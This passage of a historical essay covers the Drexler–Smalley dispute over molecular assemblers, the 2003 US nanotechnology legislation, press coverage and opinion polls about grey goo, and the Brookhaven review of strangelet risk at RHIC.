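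Smalley apologised for any offence and thanked Drexler for *Engines*, then used the comparison with enzymes against him. Drexler had said only that enzymes also work without fingers, but Smalley took him to mean that an assembler would carry something like an enzyme at the end of its arm. He asked where the enzymes would come from, whether there was a living cell inside the robot, and how the robot would detect that an enzyme had worn out. Enzymes work only in water, Smalley wrote, so they can't build anything that water destroys, and no living thing makes steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He said that if Drexler was relying on equally precise chemistry without water, that field had "eluded us for centuries", and asked him to describe it.

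Smalley overstated the importance of water. Alexander Klibanov and colleagues at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, as long as a trace of water clings to them, and industrial chemists make most of their products without enzymes. But Smalley was right to ask which reactions would be used, because a design for a factory has to specify the operations it can perform.

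Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, no cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In machine-phase chemistry, his other name for mechanosynthesis, conveyors would bring molecules together, hold them in the best position to react and keep them away from everything else. Other chemical groups fixed around the reaction could take the place of a solvent. He pointed out that manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas, without water. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

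The spring model from *Nanosystems* shows how much of this positioning could achieve. To push the tip of an arm a distance d away from its target takes an energy of

E = ½sd²

where s is the arm's stiffness. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre and d is 0.15 nanometres, about the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, E is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is some 27 times kT, the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. The odds of heat supplying that much energy shrink in proportion to e^(−E/kT), so the arm would stray to the neighbouring atom roughly once in several hundred billion attempts.

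Smalley's better point was that two molecules in exactly the right place can still react in the wrong way. In the final letter, he compared Drexler's method to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and wrote, "Chemistry, like love, is more subtle than that." The unwanted reaction is rare only if its energy barrier is much higher than the wanted reaction's. To make it as rare as a misplaced molecule, the difference would again have to be about 27 kT, or roughly a fifth of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. Only some pairs of molecules meet that condition, and making the arm stiffer would not change which ones do.

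Drexler partly conceded this. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he wrote, the engineer should change the conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that the things anyone could reliably make this way would be "a very, very short list". Their whole disagreement was about how long that list is, and neither of them supplied it. The exchange contains one worked example, in a picture caption. A tool carries a molecule that ends in a very reactive carbon atom and pushes it into a strained double bond on the object being built. The tool then twists a quarter turn, which breaks one of the two bonds still connecting it to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. This is at least a design for a finger that doesn't stick, but nobody had carried it out, and Drexler did not say how many other such reactions he had or how the tool would pick up its next load.

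He also said little about how to build the first factory. He sensibly suggested starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid and working upwards, which was close to the protein route in *Engines of Creation*, but he didn't give a plan for doing this.

Smalley also left gaps. He never explained why diamond grown from gas didn't count as chemistry without water, and only repeated that any such system "will need a liquid medium". He didn't address the factory Drexler had described, and kept arguing against a free-living robot, which Drexler had just said he was not proposing. Worst of all, he wrote that because Drexler had failed to provide a working strategy, he must "implicitly concur" that the idea could not work, even though Drexler could fail to convince him without agreeing with him.

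### "You and people around you have scared our children"

Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by describing a recent school visit near Houston, where he spoke to about 700 pupils. They had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best thirty. Nearly half took self-copying robots for granted, and he said most of the pupils were deeply worried about what would happen as the robots spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. He asked other chemists to join him in "turning on the light" and promised there would be no such monster as the self-copying robot.

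Thirty prize essays are a poor sample of what children think, and Drexler was probably not the main source of their fear. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of predatory nanorobots, had been a bestseller the year before. As The New Atlantis objected, frightening children also does not make an idea false. The story is better evidence about Smalley, who had told Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology would draw young people into science as Sputnik had, and now found that some of the keenest were afraid of it.

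Baum states in his introduction to the letters that Smalley, besides his scientific objection, believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler had made the same point in his open letter, quoting Smalley's line about the nightmare dream and the need for the NNI to go forward. Drexler replied that he had always wanted the research to continue, because a hostile country might otherwise develop the technology first. He also warned that an attempt to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and would leave Smalley's colleagues "at risk of a destructive backlash".

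Drexler's predicted backlash depended on somebody proving false the claims that assemblers were impossible. No such backlash came, but nobody built an assembler that would have shown the public it had been misled. His general point, that people will trust experts less if something an expert said would never happen then happens, is still a good one. Smalley himself had once remarked that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong", and Drexler quoted this back to him.

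Smalley could have defended the NNI without saying "never", by saying only that nothing it paid for would bring a replicator noticeably closer. In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, Ball gave this as one of his reasons for not worrying about grey goo. He doubted that Drexler's machines would work, but also pointed out that they were far beyond anything scientists could do and that nobody was seriously trying to build them. That argument would have reassured most people, and it would have remained true even if Drexler's calculations turned out to be right.

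### The House hearing of April 2003

*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records a House Committee on Science hearing on 9 April to consider a bill that would give the NNI a basis in law. The committee's briefing paper mentioned Joy and *Prey*. Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman, said he did not share the fear of grey goo, but worried that the debate about nanotechnology "could turn into gray goo".

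Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute agreed that somebody should study the nanoparticles already on sale, but told the committee that molecular manufacturing, though perhaps decades away, would matter far more. She asked only that the bill provide for a "basic feasibility review" in which supporters and critics would put their case to unbiased physicists. She said the review would also help nanoparticle companies, because fear of molecular manufacturing was spreading to existing nanotechnology. Smalley had raised a substantive objection, whether or not it was right, so she weakened her case by adding that in twenty years she had not seen a single substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing.

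Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice who ran a centre on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, wanted the money spent on more immediate problems. She described how genetically modified crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt", partly, she thought, because the industry had published too little about their safety. When a sunscreen user asked whether its tiny ceramic particles were harmful, the only honest answer was "No one knows." The Environmental Protection Agency had set aside just $500,000 the year before to study such effects. Colvin proposed spending 5 per cent of the research budget on social and environmental studies, as the Human Genome Project had done for ethics. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the National Science Foundation's social research came to less than 0.4 per cent of all federal spending on nanotechnology over the NNI's first four years.

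Colvin was more careful than Smalley about self-copying machines. She said that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea, that none of the NNI's official goals included it, and that she "would never say nothing is ever possible". The goals are weak evidence against the idea, because their writers had good reason to leave it out. But her argument about priorities doesn't depend on them. Money was limited, so it made sense to begin with particles that people were already putting on their skin.

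The other two witnesses disagreed about self-replication. Ray Kurzweil called it the greatest danger in the field and recommended more spending on defences, again using antivirus software as his example. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, rejected the comparison because computer viruses stay inside computers. He thought the most important question about any technology was whether people could undo its effects, and he proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen like juries, to consider it. He advised against creating a profession of nanotechnology ethicists because bioethicists, he said in his written statement, "rarely say 'no'".

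### The study that disappeared

According to *The New Atlantis*, one version of the bill included the review Peterson wanted, a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically possible, with a timetable and a research agenda if it was. Late in the process, somebody changed the wording. The final text provided for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a pattern without a machine to place them. This was already known to be possible, since soap molecules do it when they form a film.

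Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked them as "denizens of their mom's basements" who had imagined a "devious cabal". But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked the staff of Senator John McCain, whose committee was handling the bill, to remove the study. This shows that the companies wanted the question dropped, though it doesn't prove that their lobbying changed the text. A finding that Drexler was wrong would have suited them very well, but they may have feared the opposite finding, or just the headlines that any official study of replicators would produce.

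On 20 November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas told the House approvingly that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". President Bush signed the Act, which authorised $3.7 billion over four years, on 3 December, two days after the Drexler and Smalley letters appeared. Congress had removed the study that might have shown whether replicators were possible, but in another section it ordered a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, which was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and defensive technologies.

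In *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, Hughes describes a panel discussion afterwards at which Drexler faced defenders of the NNI. Hughes was firmly on Drexler's side, so his account of the other side's motives calls for some caution, but the argument he reports sounds plausible. Drexler could not get money for experiments because there had been no feasibility study, and he could not get a feasibility study because he had no experiments. When another panellist called the Foresight Institute a religion, Drexler complained that this was the third slur of the day.

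### The National Research Council's review

In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *A Matter of Size*, an independent review of the NNI required by the 2003 Act. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the panel also considered Drexler's proposal. Smalley had died of cancer in October 2005.

The panel accepted that engineers could make theoretical calculations about molecular manufacturing systems, and it did not call such systems impossible. But it concluded that the range of reactions they could carry out and their error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also could not say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments to test the models.

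This was less than Peterson had hoped for, and it suited neither side. Drexler had written that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but the panel thought that calculations alone, however careful, could not settle the matter. Its view did not support Smalley's "never" either, since nobody can rule out a machine whose performance is unpredictable. The first item on the panel's list, the range of reactions, is the one Smalley had asked about. The recommendation also offered a way out of the circle that Hughes described, because it called for experiments without requiring that they had already been done.

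### Mechanosynthesis since 2006

A few scientists have done such experiments. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham a grant to test reactions that Freitas and Merkle had designed for building diamond. His group learned to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface back and forth by pushing them with a microscope tip, but did not build anything out of diamond.

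David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester took a route closer to the one Whitesides preferred. In 2017 they described a molecule with an arm that swings between two positions, holding another molecule against a different catalyst in each. By choosing the order of the positions, they could make any one of four products. The machines float in a liquid, and the chemists move all the arms at once by adding acid or other chemicals to the flask, much as every assembler in Merkle's broadcast architecture would respond to the same signal. Leigh's machine shows that position can decide the outcome of a reaction, though it could make only those four products.

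In 2025 a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported a solution to the old problem of not knowing exactly how the atoms at the end of a microscope's tip are arranged. They fixed specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and used them as the tools, with the tip as the object to work on. The molecules reliably pulled single hydrogen atoms off the tip. Charles Musgrave had won Foresight's first prize in 1993 for modelling a tool to do almost the same thing, so going from a computer model to a working reaction took about thirty years.

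Joy had expected the breakthrough within twenty years, by 2020. By December 2026 there was still no assembler, or any machine that makes its own parts by mechanosynthesis. Chemists can make a few chosen bonds mechanically, one at a time, which is more than Smalley's article would suggest and far less than Joy feared. At one atom a second, which would be fast for these microscopes, building the billion-atom replicator in Drexler's example would take about 32 years, compared with the 1,000 seconds he had allowed.

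## 2001 to 2006: press coverage and what the public knew and feared

When pollsters started asking about nanotechnology in 2001, few people could say what it was, and only a small minority thought it would do harm. But many scientists in nanoscale research expected the public to turn against them, and some thought it had already begun to. Richard Smalley was among those who thought stories about self-copying robots had frightened people.

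### American newspapers from 1986

Before 2000, newspapers mentioned nanotechnology so rarely that hardly anyone could have learned to fear grey goo from them. In *Metaphor Usage in Early Press Coverage of Nanotechnology*, Ten Eyck and Hernandez (2009) searched an archive of American newspapers for words beginning with "nanotech". They found 18 articles from 1986 to 1995, 161 from 1996 to 1999, 239 in 2000 and 1,490 in 2004. The archive probably holds fewer newspapers for the early years, which would exaggerate the growth, but even several times 18 articles would be very few for a country with well over a thousand daily newspapers.

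The count more than tripled in 2000, when Clinton announced the NNI and Joy published his essay, and the figures cannot be used to separate their effects. Ball thought grey goo had not really reached the public until Joy wrote about it. That fits the dates, though the audience may have been smaller than "the public" suggests. In August 2002 the *New York Times* described the argument over grey goo as one that had, until recently, involved only a small community of researchers and experts.

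A few journalists had noticed the danger much earlier. In July 1987 the *Washington Post* warned that armies and terrorists would misuse the technology on purpose, which worried it more than an industrial accident in which "some bionic bozo escapes from a vat of chemicals". It also warned against dismissing these risks as science fiction. Drexler and Phoenix took much the same view of the risks in 2004. The first article in the sample that Ten Eyck and Hernandez rated negative overall did not appear until 1996. It was a review of a novel in which a nanotechnological virus turns women into vampiric dolls.

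The two sociologists read 683 of the articles, including every one they found from before 2000. They rated 55 per cent as positive, 40 per cent as neutral or balanced and 5 per cent as negative. They also recorded the metaphors that reporters used to explain the subject. Of 225 articles with a metaphor, 54 mentioned the width of a human hair, 25 mentioned a soccer ball or a dome (the shape of a buckyball), and two mentioned grey goo (runaway replicators). The count slightly understates how often grey goo appeared, because they recorded only one metaphor per article, and they quote two other articles, from 2002 and 2004, that describe it. Even so, it appeared far less often than the comparison with a hair.

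Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) seems to give the opposite impression, stating that grey goo had attracted more attention in the popular press than any other concern. Both can be true, because grey goo was the best known of a few worries in coverage that was mostly cheerful and, for most readers, easy to miss. Andrew Laing, whose company surveyed leading American and Canadian newspapers in 2004, said the most notable thing about the coverage was "the lack of it". According to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*, the average outlet carried little more than one substantial item a month.

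Individual newspapers show the same pattern. In *Imagining nanotechnology*, Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005) found 110 articles on nanotechnology in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2003 and 66 in the London *Independent*. The American paper wrote considerably more about benefits. Discussion of risks increased in both countries between 2002 and 2003, mostly because of a novel, a campaign group's report and a speech by Prince Charles.

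### *Prey*, the ETC Group and Prince Charles

Michael Crichton, who had written *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey* in November 2002. In the novel, swarms of tiny machines escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, multiply, and learn to hunt people. Stories about nanotechnology were already common. *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'* cites a bibliography of 189 books, novels and anthologies in English, published between the mid-1980s and November 2003. But Crichton had far more readers than the other writers. Phillips (2003) reported in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* that a film of *Prey* was already finished, but none has appeared.

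There is little evidence that *Prey* changed anyone's mind. In a national survey in 2004, 8 per cent of Americans said they had read the novel or talked about it, but this did not predict how they weighed the risks of nanotechnology against its benefits. Joachim Schummer, a philosopher, studied which books Amazon's customers bought together and found no direct link between *Prey* and any work of non-fiction, so few readers seem to have gone on to find out whether the danger was real. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reviewed both studies and 18 others for a network of science museums and concluded that nobody had yet found that fiction influenced public attitudes. These findings do not rule out an effect on a small number of people, such as the keen pupils near Houston who had alarmed Smalley.

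The ETC Group, a small organisation based in Winnipeg, was formerly called the Rural Advancement Foundation International. Under that name it had fought the seed company Monsanto and coined the name "terminator" for the company's sterile seeds, and the outcry led Monsanto to drop them. The group's director, Pat Mooney, had left school early and had no scientific training, but he was very good at politics. In 2002 campaigners tried to win support for a moratorium on nanomaterials from heads of state at the World Summit in Johannesburg. In January 2003 the group published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report on nanotechnology, and called for a moratorium until researchers had agreed on safety procedures.

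The ETC Group wanted the moratorium because new materials might be poisonous, not because of assemblers. Mooney thought grey goo was less of a threat than what he called green goo, meaning engineered living things that got out of control. Yeast and fungi can already copy themselves, so nobody would have to solve the problem that had defeated everyone who tried to build an assembler. Freeman Dyson had made a similar point against Joy in 2000. Vicki Colvin of Rice University told Phillips that there was no better evidence for green goo than for grey. She was right that nobody had demonstrated either, but the two differ considerably because bacteria exist and assemblers do not.

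Journalists were already mixing up these dangers. Phillips wrote that Joy had imagined "hordes of mutant nanoparticles" committing genocide, but Joy had written about machines that copy themselves, which nanoparticles can't do. A reader who didn't know the difference could easily have mistaken news about a toxic particle for news about grey goo.

Anderson, Allan and colleagues (2005), in *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press*, identify Prince Charles's intervention in April 2003 as the main cause of much of the reporting in British newspapers over the following fifteen months. The newspapers said that the prince was afraid of grey goo, and scientists and politicians answered him on that basis. Highfield (2003), in *Small cause for concern*, told *Spectator* readers that the idea sounded like a cracking plot for a science-fiction novel because it was one. The Labour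 MP Ian Gibson, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, also took the prince's nightmare to be a swarm of molecular robots. But the words Gibson quotes from the prince in *Prince Charles must not bring his prejudice to the nanotechnology debate* are "enormous environmental and social risks", which fit a toxic particle at least as well.

In July 2004 the prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-copying robots would one day devour the planet. His denial came too late to matter much, since the fear had already spread. *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, published by the ETC Group in May 2003, had noted that his concerns put grey goo on front pages around the world, though the group also supposed that many people were still wondering what the fuss was about.

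### From replicators to particles

The *New York Times* article of August 2002 began with "the great Gray Goo debate" and called many of the risks under discussion "cartoony or vague", but within a few paragraphs it turned to a professor at Rice who had warned that carbon nanotubes might become "the next asbestos". Asbestos is dangerous because its fibres are thin enough to breathe in and too long and durable for the body to clear from the lungs, where they can cause cancer decades later. Nanotubes are also long, thin and durable. Experiments can test whether they do the same harm without first settling the argument between Drexler and Smalley.

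Early results gave some cause for concern. Very small particles from polluted air damaged cells more than larger particles did. In March 2004 a researcher told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that buckyballs could cause extensive brain damage in fish. Buckyballs, Smalley's own discovery, were among the first products of nanoscale research to come under suspicion. Colvin told Physics Today that she and her colleagues had expected buckyballs to be inert but "they're not," and that dumping them in a river would probably kill a lot of fish. But her group had also found a simple way to make them non-toxic, so manufacturers could learn from her work what to change.

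In July 2004 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that insurers feared nanotechnology could lead to a repeat of the asbestos lawsuits, which had cost them enormous sums since the 1970s. But Ten Eyck and Hernandez found only 27 articles up to 2004 that mentioned both asbestos and nanotechnology, and 15 of those came from news agencies or specialist publications.

In June 2003, soon after the prince's intervention, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report came out at the end of July 2004. The working group discussed grey goo in an annex. It had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were interested in building them. Most of its advice on safety concerned loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended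 that regulators treat a substance in either form as a new chemical even if they had already approved it in larger pieces, that factories and laboratories handle it as if it were hazardous, and that nobody deliberately release it into the environment until more was known.

The working group rejected a moratorium and, The Independent reported, warned that over-zealous laws could put Britain at a disadvantage. The ETC Group therefore did not get the moratorium it wanted, though its main concern now had official support. Warnings about molecular manufacturing received less support, because the working group saw no sign that anyone could build the dangerous replicators that Phoenix and Drexler had written, seven weeks earlier, that governments could and should prohibit. It therefore saw nothing to regulate.

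### What people told the pollsters

Nobody seems to have run a good national survey on nanotechnology in the late 1990s, when Drexler's critics were at their most scornful. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, wrote that in the United States there had been "practically no history of public awareness" of the subject, let alone public reaction to it. Any claim about how the public felt about grey goo in those years, including that people were indifferent, is therefore a guess.

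The earliest figures come from 2001. William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation, analysed the answers of 3,909 people who had volunteered for an Internet survey. Nearly six in ten agreed that humans would benefit from nanotechnology, which the survey described as building structures, materials and machines atom by atom. Fewer than one in ten agreed that the technologies of the twenty-first century were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". That phrase is from the line *Wired* had printed under the title of Joy's essay, so the answers came close to directly measuring agreement with his argument.

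Respondents rejected Joy's view by a wide margin, but they were an unusual group. People who volunteer for a web survey about technology are likely to be fonder of it than their neighbours. Bainbridge also had a professional interest in the result, since he and Mihail Roco had edited the papers of the NNI's workshop on social implications. On the other hand, the respondents were the sort of people who might have read *Wired*. Bainbridge found that people who supported nanotechnology also tended to support the space programme, nuclear power and research on cloning. Support for nanotechnology was unrelated to belief in things like machines that measure the human spirit, which could have given some reassurance to the chemists who feared that Drexler had made their field look like a cult.

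Gaskell and colleagues had much better samples. Interviewers questioned about 15,000 people in the European Union face to face in September and October 2002, and about 850 Americans by telephone between December 2002 and February 2003. They asked whether nanotechnology would improve "our way of life in the next 20 years", have no effect or make things worse. Fifty per cent of Americans and 29 per cent of Europeans expected an improvement, while 4 per cent of Americans and 6 per cent of Europeans expected a change for the worse. Twelve per cent of each group expected no effect, and 35 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Europeans did not know. The American interviews began within weeks of *Prey*'s publication, and about 34 of the 850 respondents expected nanotechnology to make things worse.

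As Gaskell and colleagues say, these answers mostly reveal what people thought of technology in general. The word was unfamiliar, so some people said they didn't know, and others judged it by more familiar things. The survey also asked about eight familiar technologies, from solar energy to mobile telephones. Among Americans who were optimistic about just two of the eight, 60 per cent were also optimistic about nanotechnology. Among Europeans, the share was similar only for those who were optimistic about seven.

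For every 100 Americans who did not know, about 143 expected an improvement. In Europe the number was about 55, so the odds of expecting an improvement rather than not knowing were some 61 per cent lower. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, interest in science, and views about nature, business and the people in charge, the difference shrank to 20 per cent. Most of the gap between the continents therefore seems to come from who the respondents were and what they valued, but the comparison is rough because the adjusted calculation left out nearly half of them.

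In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University asked people what they were afraid of, which neither of these surveys did. They had 1,536 American adults interviewed by telephone. According to Flagg's summary of the results, about four in ten thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and another four in ten thought they would be equal, which leaves roughly two in ten who expected more risk than benefit. After hearing a definition, 83 per cent said they were hopeful and 74 per cent said they were not worried. The interviewers then read out five possible risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. The largest group, 32 per cent, chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. An arms race came second, and the "uncontrollable spread of nano-robots" came last.

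Because each person could choose only one risk, a risk could come last on that list and still frighten people. Another American survey in 2004 let people agree or disagree with each statement separately. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein analysed the answers of 706 adults. Sixteen per cent agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-copying robots, compared with 60 per cent who agreed that it might lead to a loss of privacy. The robots were again the risk that the fewest people chose. Sixteen per cent is not negligible, but people can agree on the telephone that something may happen without worrying much about it.

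Most of these people were hearing about the subject for the first time. On average, they got one of Cobb and Macoubrie's three true-or-false statements right, which is worse than guessing would produce, though some may have declined to answer. The Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) nevertheless credited the American public with a "remarkably accurate understanding". The institute had reason to be pleased, because people had ranked the risk of an arms race well above that of runaway robots, as Drexler did by then.

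In January 2004, nine months after the prince had been on Britain's front pages, the market-research firm BMRB interviewed 1,005 British adults face to face for the Royal Society's inquiry. According to CORDIS's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile*, 29 per cent said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could offer a definition, right or wrong. Of those who offered one, 68 per cent thought it would make things better. That is only about 130 people, or one in eight of the whole sample, so the survey is a poor guide to what informed Britons thought. But it is excellent evidence about the reach of the grey goo headlines. Seven people in ten had not heard of nanotechnology after all that coverage, so the coverage cannot have terrified many Britons.

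Some people may have heard of grey goo, or seen robots swarm in a film, without connecting either with the word "nanotechnology". The surveys' first question would have missed these people. A later question in Cobb and Macoubrie's survey would not have, because it mentioned the robots explicitly, but few Americans picked the robots.

People raised different worries in longer discussions. BMRB also held workshops where 40 people heard from scientists and then talked among themselves. They liked the idea of new materials and medical uses. They asked about long-term side effects, what would happen to discarded products, whether jobs would disappear, and whether companies or governments would gain more control over society. In the United States, for *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government*, Macoubrie (2005) gave twelve groups a few pages to read about the research,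 its uses and the agencies that regulated it. The share who thought benefits would exceed risks rose from 16 per cent before reading to 41 per cent afterwards, mainly because fewer people were unsure. Their main concerns were effects nobody had predicted, damage to health, and whether the regulators were capable of doing their job.

### The fear of another GM dispute

The European rejection of genetically modified (GM) food, which Brown and Duguid had cited against Joy, showed scientists how quickly an industry could lose public support. American exporters had shipped modified soya beans mixed with ordinary ones, so European shoppers could not choose between them. British shoppers were especially suspicious because officials had told them for years that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", was safe, and it had turned out to kill people. Newspapers wrote about "Franken-foods",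 and protesters destroyed experimental crops.

Many people in nanoscale research thought their field would be the next target of public hostility after GM food. Stanley Williams, who ran a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Physics Today that such hostility was "the biggest danger we face in this field". Protesters had turned up that January at the ground-breaking for a government nanotechnology laboratory in Berkeley. Peter Singer, a bioethicist at the University of Toronto, warned of a showdown like the one over GM food, and said that scientists who thought grey goo too silly to discuss should consider the consequences of staying silent. Researchers also had reason to worry about the ETC Group, which had already beaten a much bigger opponent than a university chemistry department. The Independent reported that scientists wanted a public debate about the Royal Society's findings to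 stop people from labelling nanotechnology "another GM".

Smalley thought the comparison went too far. "After all, we're not advising that you eat nanotech stuff," he told Phillips. This was a reasonable point, though Smalley himself worried that the field could lose its support because of fear of robots.

The surveys give some support to those who feared a public backlash. Half of Europeans had no opinion of nanotechnology, and a scandal could have turned them against it. About half of Americans in 2004 had little trust in business leaders to protect them from its risks, and distrust of companies had done a great deal to turn Europeans against genetically modified food. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, reported an experiment with 1,850 people. Although they knew very little about nanotechnology, their opinions about its risks depended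 largely on an immediate good or bad feeling, which suggests that facts might do little to prevent a backlash. Scheufele, Lewenstein and a colleague likewise found that knowing more about nanotechnology increased support less among people who were already worried about it.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the public was calm. Dislike of GM crops did not automatically spread to nanotechnology. In 2002 Danes, Swedes and Luxembourgers were about as optimistic about nanotechnology as Americans, although on average all three populations opposed modified crops. When Cobb gave respondents extra information about risks, their attitudes moved by ten percentage points at most. A sentence heard over the telephone is much weaker than a newspaper campaign, but by then Britain had also been through a newspaper campaign.

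Surveys of European opinion are the best test of whether *Prey*, *The Big Down* and the prince frightened the public. In 2005 interviewers asked about 33,000 people a question similar to the one used in 2002. Around half expected nanotechnology to have a positive effect on life over the next twenty years, up from 29 per cent in 2002, and 40 per cent did not know. About a tenth therefore gave one of the two other answers, harm or no effect, down from 18 per cent in 2002. The wording had changed slightly, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but three years of grey goo headlines had plainly not frightened most Europeans.

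Williams and Smalley were probably right to worry about public trust but wrong about what threatened it. Williams said that "no one with half a brain" took grey goo seriously, and very few people outside the field seem to have done so. The public cared more about surveillance, whether products were safe, and whether companies would tell them if they were not. In a 2006 study in Nature Nanotechnology, Steven Currall and colleagues found that Americans rated nanotechnology as riskier and less beneficial than solar power or vaccination. In a separate web survey of 4,542 likely consumers, a product's benefits did more to persuade people to use it when its risks were low. Promising great benefits would therefore do little to help a manufacturer if its particles turned out to be harmful.

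Public awareness of nanotechnology grew slowly. In a telephone poll of 1,014 American adults in August 2006, six years after Joy's essay and nearly four after *Prey*, 42 per cent said they had heard nothing about it. One in ten had heard a lot and another 20 per cent had heard something, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*.

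## 1999 to 2026: the argument over whether a speculative risk deserves attention

Polls could show that few people feared runaway replicators, but not whether the fear was justified. Joy had called for relinquishment and Freitas had calculated how fast an outbreak might spread, but neither could say how likely the disaster was. In 1999 an American physics laboratory had to answer a similar question about a machine it had already built, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. The laboratory investigated, and physicists published numbers that others could check.

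### A question for Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, fired gold nuclei at each other at almost the speed of light. The collisions made tiny drops of matter as hot as the universe was just after the Big Bang. When *Scientific American* described the machine in March 1999, readers wrote to ask whether it could make a black hole.

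The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, told them it couldn't. He then raised a danger they had not asked about, that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert the ordinary matter around it. He compared this to ice-nine, the substance that freezes the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Wilczek added that such a disaster was not plausible, but in July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

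Physicists had dealt with a similar worry in private twenty years earlier. Kapusta (2008) recalls in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that some people at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory wondered whether an accelerator there might create superdense matter that would swallow the planet. Seven scientists discussed it for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed that it would not. Their conclusions filled one page, and the director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one. After two physicists mentioned the closed meetings in a 1993 article, the FBI listed the two as possible Unabomber targets.

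John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, Wilczek, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, for a report he could publish. Jaffe thought the question absurd. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes him as saying that Marburger, by taking the question seriously, "is also legitimizing it", because people would assume that a panel meant there was a problem. But Jaffe also understood that ignoring the question would have made the laboratory look careless.

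### The Moon as evidence

The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues later revised for a journal, is mostly about strangelets. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four things were all true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest in something solid. A collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be most stable with a negative charge.

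A strangelet's charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them and do no harm, but a negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this process once it had begun.

They thought all four conditions unlikely, especially the last two. Strangelets would be cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one in a collision would be like producing "an ice cube in a furnace". Extrapolating from earlier experiments, they estimated that a typical negative strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the chance of making one in that time at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

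They also had evidence that relied less on theory. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking iron in the Moon's surface for billions of years. About 10²⁸ of these collisions have been at least as energetic as those in an older Brookhaven accelerator, and none has destroyed the Moon.

The calculation limits *p*, the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. On the Moon, where a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, the strangelet would usually fly on into the ground and break up. In RHIC the beams met head-on and could leave it almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assumed that only one in a million would survive on the Moon, so the expected number of survivors is 10²² × *p*. If that number were much larger than one, the Moon would probably be gone, so *p* is probably not much more than 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit on the total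 risk of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one chance in 50 billion.

The limit gets weaker as the comparison gets closer to what RHIC did. It is one in 100,000 for iron at RHIC's full energy. Nuclei as heavy as gold are rare in cosmic rays at that energy, and for them the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

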